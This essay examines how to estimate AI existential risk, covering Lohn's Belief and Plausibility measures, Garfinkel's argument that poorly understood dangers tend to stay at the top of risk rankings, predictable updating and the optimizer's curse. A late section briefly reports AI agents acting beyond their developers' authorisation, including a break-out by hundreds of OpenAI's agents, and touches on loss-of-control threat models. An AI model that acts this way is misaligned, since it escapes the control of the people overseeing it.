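Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, proposes asking experts for more than a single probability, because one number doesn't show how much of an answer comes from evidence and how much from ignorance. Lohn would also report *Belief*, which measures the evidence for a catastrophe, and *Plausibility*, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. Belief in this technical sense differs from credence.

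He illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, or 17%. At most four sides could have one, so its Plausibility is 4/6, or 67%. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. But that assumes the hidden sides are like the visible ones. If you thought each hidden side was equally likely to have a star or not, you would say 5/12, or 42%.

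Lohn then takes two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that there will be a catastrophe, and assumes they have independent evidence. The result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

If the remaining 85% for one expert and 80% for the other are pure ignorance, neither has any evidence against a catastrophe, so Plausibility is 100%. The share for which both are ignorant is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, which leaves a Belief of 32%.

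If each expert's remaining confidence is that there will be *no* catastrophe, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict between them. Yager's rule treats conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 3% + 29% = 32%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or about 4.2%.

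In the third case, an analyst again reads the rest as confidence in safety but considers each expert only 30% reliable. Multiplying by 0.3 reduces the first expert's 15% to 4.5% and the 85% to 25.5%, and the remaining 70% becomes ignorance. The second expert's figures shrink in the same way. The last row shows the results of Yager's rule.

| What the analyst assumes | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
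| The rest is ignorance | 32% | 100% |
| The rest is confidence in safety | 3% | 32% |
| The rest is confidence in safety, but each expert is only 30% reliable | 7.6% | 59% |

The same two opinions can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%, a range that spans a 10% threshold. This is a good reason to ask experts what they mean, because Lohn's method can't make up for a survey that asked only for a probability. AI experts have also mostly read the same papers, so their evidence isn't independent. For experts who share evidence, Lohn uses a method closer to averaging, which lowers the 7.6% to 5.2%.

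The method is more useful for identifying what people disagree about. Lohn shows that the sceptics at 0.1% and the concerned group at 25% could in principle have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. For that to be so, the sceptics would need strong evidence against catastrophe (a Plausibility of about 50%), while the concerned group would need hardly any evidence either way (a Plausibility of nearly 100%). Their actual reasons suggest that they also differ about the evidence *for* catastrophe, but nobody asked them the questions that would show by how much.

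Lohn admits that the rules for combining experts can give strange results, and that Belief and Plausibility still try to "quantify the unknowable". Plausibility also creates a problem for ranking risks, because it is high for any danger nobody has studied, since nobody has found evidence against it. A funder who ranked dangers by Plausibility would put the least understood ones first, while a funder who used Belief would put them last, even if some of them were deadly.

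### What a survey can establish

Under the credence definition, a good enough survey settles whether AI is a major risk. Once someone has chosen whom to ask, how to word the question, what threshold to set and whether to use the median or the mean, the only remaining problem is getting honest answers from enough people.

Under the chance definition, even a perfect survey would only be evidence, and its strength would depend on whether the experts would have answered differently if the danger weren't real. Suppose someone has a 10% credence that AI is a major risk, and thinks there is a 60% probability that AI researchers would be this worried if it is one and a 40% probability if it isn't. After reading the survey, their credence should rise only to about 14%.

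Astronomers' opinions about an asteroid would be much stronger evidence than AI researchers' opinions about extinction. If astronomers had a 95% chance of raising the alarm about an asteroid that was going to hit the Earth, and a 1% chance of raising it about one that wasn't, their alarm should raise a 10% credence in an impact to about 91%. AI researchers may understand their own systems well, but they have never been able to check a forecast of extinction against what happened, and a survey with a higher response rate wouldn't change that.

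## Climate change and AI compared

*We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* compares AI with climate change, and the comparison makes sense only if "major" refers to the actual chance of catastrophe. Astronomers can usually find out within weeks or months whether an asteroid is worth worrying about, but nobody can yet do the same for AI. Garfinkel thinks this difference helps to explain which dangers people fear most.

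In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts the probability of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from "unaligned" AI, roughly meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, and about 1 in 1,000 from climate change. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes his caveat that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if the AI figure were three times too high and the climate figure three times too low, AI would still be about 11 times as likely to cause one. Yet Ord calls the case for AI "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book".

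AI gets the highest risk estimate even though the evidence for the danger is so speculative. Garfinkel argues that we should expect this even if everyone reasons well, though it looks suspicious.

### Why the less understood danger stays near the top

Suppose someone who first hears about climate change and AI has a 10% credence that each is a major risk. They should expect about a 90% chance that understanding either risk much better would make them less worried. Scientists have clarified much of the risk from climate change but much less of the risk from AI, so the person's credence has probably fallen for climate change and stayed near 10% for AI. They end up more worried about AI, though nothing they have learned shows that AI is more dangerous.

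Garfinkel gives several reasons why climate change is easier to study than AI risk. Researchers have testable models, records of how past changes in temperature affected the world, evidence of how people and other species cope with different climates, and precise concepts such as temperature and sea level. In 2021, for example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed its likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause, from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C. This made the mildest outcomes less likely, along with some of the worst outcomes, which matter most for human survival.

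For AI, he finds mostly abstract arguments, loose analogies and guesses about what companies and governments will do. The one past case of intelligence emerging, human evolution, differs from AI development in important ways. When he wrote in 2022, people could also observe existing AI systems, such as programs that learned to play video games, but these were probably very unlike the systems people feared.

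An AI catastrophe is harder to define than global warming, which climate researchers measure in degrees even though they disagree about how much to expect. In one discussion, the user bgarfinkel questions the common worry that humanity will "lose control of its future". Nobody chose for farming to replace hunting and gathering, or for states and slavery to spread, so it isn't clear that humanity ever had such control. He suggests more definite worries, such as that even the most powerful people will have unusually little influence over their own lives. But that could happen even if AI systems did what their users wanted. It is also unclear whether Ord's 1 in 10 estimate includes AI that faithfully obeys a dictator.

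Garfinkel concludes that the people who study existential risk may worry so much about AI largely because it is hard to analyse. He doesn't think this makes them irrational. Someone can believe that a clearer view would probably show that AI isn't a far bigger threat than other existential risks, but might show something much worse. That person should worry more about AI now and work on it, even though better-informed people will probably later think the worry was excessive.

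This attitude depends on defining a major risk by its actual chance of catastrophe, because Garfinkel needs to be able to say both that AI is probably not a major risk and that we should still worry about it more than climate change.

### How worry can fall predictably

You can know that your credence will probably fall without having a reason to lower it now. Gregory Lewis explains why in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, the essay that partly inspired Garfinkel's post. A rational person's credence today has to equal the average of the credences they might have later, each weighted by its probability, but it doesn't have to be equally likely to rise or fall.

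Gregory Lewis uses the French presidential election of 2022. In January, someone gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% probability of winning. Since they think he will probably win, they also expect the next piece of news to favour him. If it does, they might go up to 63%, and if it doesn't, they might go down to 54%. For these to average 60%, good news for Macron must have a two-thirds probability:

2/3 × 63% + 1/3 × 54% = 60%

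So the forecaster expects a rise, but can't simply move to 63% today, because the possible fall is twice as large.

The same thing happens with any forecast that an event will occur by a certain date. The probability that a head of state will die this year drops a little each day the leader survives, then jumps to 100% if the leader dies. An observer who saw only the small drops might accuse the forecaster of lowering the probability to zero too slowly.

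Complete clarity would probably lower Garfinkel's 10% credence to zero, but could instead raise it to 100%. Partial evidence may move it less in either direction. For instance, the credence might have an 80% chance of falling to 5% and a 20% chance of rising to 30%, which also averages 10%.

But partial evidence can raise a small credence more often than it lowers it. Suppose a test can rule out a danger but never confirm it, and has a 20% chance of ruling it out. In the other 80% of cases, a credence of 10% should rise to 12.5%. The impact probability of the asteroid 2024 YR4 rose in much the same way before it fell. Garfinkel's "about a 90% chance" therefore depends on the *much* greater clarity he specifies.

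Steady falls can also make sceptics look more accurate than they are. Gregory Lewis imagines ten events that each have a 90% probability, and an overconfident forecaster who gives each of them 99%. Nine happen, so the forecaster looks better than everyone else nine times. Likewise, if ten dangers each have a 10% probability and a sceptic gives each of them 1%, most of them probably won't happen, and the sceptic will look right. If exactly one does happen, the sceptic is closer to the truth on the other nine but still has a worse Brier score overall, at 0.196 compared with 0.180 for someone who said 10% each time (lower is better).

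A steady decline can be rational, but forecasters may also move too slowly because they are stubborn or haven't noticed the evidence. Gregory Lewis says that telling the difference takes a record of many forecasts, and nobody has one for human extinction.

### Two slot machines

A commenter on Garfinkel's post compared choosing between risks to trying several slot machines to find the best one. A gambler with a good strategy spends extra time on machines that might pay very well, in order to learn more about them. But the commenter thought that an ideally rational gambler would know that these machines probably pay less than they seem to, and that we therefore should not *fear* poorly understood risks more than others.

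Garfinkel replied that learning about a danger and working to prevent it are often separate activities, whereas pulling a lever in this example does both. Garfinkel's own example has two slot machines, each of which either always pays or never pays, and pulling the lever doesn't reveal the payout. The gambler can call the manufacturer to ask about one machine, which has a model number, but the other has no markings.

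The gambler will most likely soon learn that the first machine is worthless, while still giving the second a 10% probability of paying. The gambler should then keep pulling the second lever. Garfinkel thinks we should likewise tend to fear speculative risks more.

The word "tend" matters here because Garfinkel argues that we'll usually end up more worried about hard-to-study dangers, not that they deserve more worry on average. Before the phone call, both machines are equally good bets, and the call doesn't change the average. Nine times in ten, it leaves the first machine looking worse than the second, and the rest of the time it leaves the first looking ten times better. Garfinkel later added a note that "expect" in his title has its everyday meaning.

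The commenter pointed out that with enough machines, the gambler should eventually find one that certainly pays and forget about the mysterious one. Garfinkel agreed, and said that his story works only if the list of dangers is very short. He suggested nuclear war, misaligned AI, pandemics, nanotechnology, climate change, and overpopulation or resource depletion. If research could settle all of these except AI, and each had an independent 10% chance of proving to be a certain catastrophe, there would be a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) that none of the five did, which would leave AI at the top. With seven other dangers instead of five, at least one would more likely than not prove certain.

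The same commenter gave another reason why uncertain dangers look so prominent. People stop doing definitely dangerous things, while companies can keep developing AI until somebody proves it is dangerous. This could also be true, and it would leave AI near the top of the list even if there were many more dangers to consider.

### Does any danger deserve 10%?

The argument so far takes the 10% for granted, although one commenter's figures, with one alarming idea in a hundred ending in certainty and the rest at 1%, supported only about 2%. To justify 10%, a share *s* of those ideas would have to turn out certain, where

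*s* × 1 + (1 − *s*) × 0.01 = 0.10

This gives *s* = 0.09 ÷ 0.99, or about 9%, so one idea in eleven would have to end in certainty, rather than one in a hundred.

The calculation is right, but Garfinkel's 10% applies only to his shortlist, and 9% of six dangers is about half a danger. Someone else in the thread suggested that the probabilities of the dangers that aren't certain might also settle at 5 to 25% instead of 1%. If only one idea in a hundred turned out to be certain, the others would need to average about 9% to justify an initial 10%.

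The first commenter allowed that one more fact could easily justify 10%, which is that many people have thought hard about a danger and are still worried. This treats other people's beliefs as evidence about the danger, but not as part of what "major" means. Someone who reached 10% this way should raise it less in response to surveys of AI researchers than they otherwise would, because it already reflects some of that worry.

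A danger doesn't belong on the shortlist just because it is hard to analyse. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion, which would be even harder to study than AI. Garfinkel can agree, because for him a lack of clarity can keep a danger on the shortlist only if he already gives it substantial credence. Most of the disagreement about AI is over whether it deserves that credence.

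### A technology more powerful than people

Someone could also think that Garfinkel's 10% is too low. A commenter on his post distinguished how powerful AI will become from whether that power will lead to extinction. We may have little evidence about the second question, but the commenter thought the risk was already fairly high if people could plausibly build AI systems more powerful than humans within a century. For a technology that powerful, the commenter wrote, a 50% starting credence in catastrophe "might not be unreasonable".

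*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes a similar case with a much lower number. It argues that people will eventually build AI far more capable than themselves, that we should assign at least a 1% probability to this happening within five years, and that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it. If the probability of catastrophe after such a breakthrough is 50%, the combined probability is 0.5%, which is five times Ord's figure for climate change, over five years instead of a hundred. If it is only 10%, the combined probability is 0.1%, the same as Ord's figure.

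This argument needs no detailed theory of how AI systems behave, so it is useful when we don't have one. But it relies heavily on the step from "more powerful than humans" to "likely to destroy humanity". A sceptic can accept the first claim and say the second deserves a low credence until someone argues for it properly.

In the talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff*, Garfinkel (2018) gave reasons for doubting the older arguments for that step. They often involved a single system that suddenly became far more capable than everything else, and only then received a badly worded goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Developers usually shape a system's behaviour as it becomes more capable. Machine learning systems can also learn things that nobody can specify exactly, such as how to recognise a face, so Garfinkel didn't see why human preferences should be uniquely hard for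 them. These points count against a particular story about AI, but the commenter's argument doesn't depend on that story.

The starting credence also determines which way we should expect to change our minds. Someone who starts at 50% and then learns the truth is equally likely to end up at 0% or 100%, so they have no reason to expect to become less worried. Someone who starts at 80% should expect to become more worried. Garfinkel accepts that his argument works only for people who find the case for AI risk suggestive but far from clear. He says he starts from a low credence himself, but doesn't claim to know how anyone should choose a starting point.

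### Worried more or worried too much

titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high*, agrees with Garfinkel that ranking dangers will favour speculative ones, but thinks this can make the ranking badly wrong. The blogger gives an example with two threats. Threat A has a 0.25% probability of causing extinction, but a researcher mistakenly puts it at 2%. Threat B has a 1% probability, and the researcher gets it nearly right at 1.1%. A therefore goes to the top of the list *because* the researcher made a large mistake about it. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, and it affects any ranking in which some estimates contain bigger errors than others.

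To see how large the effect could be, titotal simulated a researcher who ranks 100 threats. Most of the threats have a tiny actual probability of causing extinction, and for each tenfold increase in that probability, a tenth as many threats are at least that dangerous. The researcher's estimates are typically wrong by up to a factor of 100 in either direction. Over several thousand runs, the researcher overestimated the top-ranked threat by a median factor of about 60,000. With somewhat smaller errors and more very dangerous threats, the median was just over 100. titotal stresses that the inputs are highly uncertain and the true factor could be orders of magnitude higher or lower.

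The large factor depends partly on the simulation's assumptions about the world. The smallest actual probability it allows is 1 in 10 million, so only one threat in a million has an actual probability above 10%. Garfinkel's shortlist would be absurd in such a world. If he is right that one in ten shortlisted dangers is certain to cause a catastrophe, high estimates are much less likely to be mistakes.

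The researcher in the simulation also reports each estimate without allowing for its probable errors. A rational person who knew how common large errors were would lower the most alarming estimates before ranking anything. Garfinkel describes someone who has already done this. That person's 10% estimate for AI will probably look too high later, but it isn't too high on average, because the possible rise to 100% balances the likely fall. In titotal's simulation, nothing balances the fall, so the researcher should lower the estimate now.

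In both accounts, the top danger will probably turn out to be smaller than people thought. We would need many such dangers to tell whether estimates of risk rise often enough to make up for the times they fall. Real estimates such as Ord's may already include some correction for error, but it is hard to know whether it is large enough.

### How much is it worth to find out?

In practice, the difference between a known 10% chance and a 10% credence most clearly affects research. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units and a policy would certainly prevent it. If everybody knows the chance is 10%, further research into that chance is worth nothing, and the policy is worth adopting only if it costs less than 10 units.

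Suppose the danger is like Garfinkel's slot machines, either harmless or certain to cause a catastrophe. If the policy costs less than 10 units, a government without further research should adopt it, but nine times in ten perfect research would show that the policy is unnecessary and save its cost. If the policy costs more than 10 units, a government without further research should do nothing, but perfect research would reveal the one case in ten where the policy is worth adopting.

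| Cost of prevention | Value of perfect research if the 10% is a known chance | Value of perfect research if the danger is either harmless or certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 |
| 50 | 0 | 5 |
| 90 | 0 | 1 |

Research is most valuable when the government would otherwise find it hardest to decide whether to pay for prevention. It has little value when prevention is very cheap, because the government may as well act without research, or when prevention costs nearly as much as the catastrophe would.

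Research on AI rarely gives perfect answers. If a study has a one in five chance of settling the question and otherwise reveals nothing, it is worth a fifth as much as a perfect study, or 1.8 units when prevention costs 10. For climate change, we can use Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 and again suppose that the danger is either harmless or certain to cause catastrophe. Perfect research would then be worth about 0.09 units at the same cost of prevention, about a twentieth as much as the unreliable AI study. This compares only research into whether each danger will end humanity's prospects. Floods, heatwaves and failed harvests are good reasons to study climate change and reduce emissions either way.

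Garfinkel's advice fits this reasoning. In 2018 he thought that examining the case for AI might be especially valuable because it could influence priorities for years. He called the published arguments indecisive but still considered AI safety and governance more promising than most causes, partly because fewer than a hundred people worked on the long-term problems. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he said he would want the arguments "much more well analysed" before telling people in other good jobs to switch to AI.

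The gambler at the slot machines can wait for the manufacturer to answer the phone, but AI companies may not wait for researchers to settle whether their systems are dangerous. If the answer might come too late, some prevention has to start before it arrives, and research that gives a rough answer this year may be more useful than research that gives a definite one in ten years.

### What 2025 and 2026 added

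Recent climate research has mostly refined an already detailed picture. In 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme projected up to 2.8 °C of warming this century under existing policies, down from 3.1 °C in the previous year's report, partly because its methods changed. In all 34 climate models that Jonathan Baker of Britain's Met Office and colleagues examined, the Atlantic currents that help to warm northern Europe weakened but kept going, even under extreme conditions. Later that year Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues found that in model runs continuing beyond 2100, the northern part of this circulation often shut down after that date if emissions stayed high.

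These findings are mixed. A shutdown of the currents would be a disaster for farming in much of Europe, but it would fall far short of human extinction, and the findings give little reason to change a 1 in 1,000 credence much. They also show what Garfinkel means by clarity. When scientists disagreed about the currents, they could run dozens of models and find that much of the answer depended on how far ahead they looked.

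The evidence about AI has changed more than the evidence about climate change. In 2022 Garfinkel could point to programs playing video games. By 2026 people could study AI agents that had worked on real computer networks and done things their developers had not authorised, as in the break-out by hundreds of OpenAI's agents. This is some of the evidence he found missing, because researchers can now examine actual behaviour instead of relying on a thought experiment about disobedient machines.

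AI has no equivalent of climate models, because nobody can put a more capable system into a tested model and calculate how often people would permanently lose control. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal similarly argues that even a good trend in deaths from today's AI would describe the current technology and not the future systems that people fear. An agent that breaks out of a test is better evidence than a death count because it shows a mechanism that could matter later, but how far that mechanism would go in a much more capable system is still a guess.

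In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel also warned about "justification drift", where people stay just as worried while their reasons keep changing. Worry based on the recent incidents could be an example, since they don't involve one system suddenly becoming far more capable than everything else, as the older stories did. But the incidents do support the older prediction that AI systems would pursue goals in ways their designers hadn't intended. They do little to change the case for the rest of the old argument.

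Worry about AI has probably risen, judging by surveys of AI researchers, although their median estimate doubled before most of this evidence appeared. How much any one person's estimate of the risk should have risen depends on what they already expected. rohinmshah complained on the forum LessWrong about people who assume that every impressive new AI result should change his forecasts, as if he hadn't expected it. Someone who was sure in 2022 that AI agents would soon break their developers' rules should hardly have changed their estimate when it happened.

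A rise like this is compatible with Garfinkel's argument, and may even have been likely. Suppose that in 2022 someone had a 10% credence that AI was a major risk. They thought serious incidents by 2026 were 90% likely if it was and 50% likely if it wasn't, because faulty software can cause trouble without threatening humanity. Incidents should then raise their credence to about 17%, and a lack of incidents should lower it to about 2%. The overall probability of incidents was 54%, so they should have thought it more likely than not that they would be more worried by 2026. Complete clarity would still have had a 90% chance of lowering their worry, and from 17% it should still have about a five in six chance of doing so.

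A rise to near certainty would be harder for him to dismiss. He gave that outcome about a 10% probability, whereas someone who started at 50% thought it five times as likely, so it would be evidence that his starting credence was too low. One such case still wouldn't refute a claim about what happens nine times in ten. Refuting it would take repeated cases in which greater clarity raised the estimated risk. If three or more of the six dangers on his shortlist turned out to be major, his claim would be much harder to defend, because the probability of that is only about 1.6% if each independently has a 10% chance.
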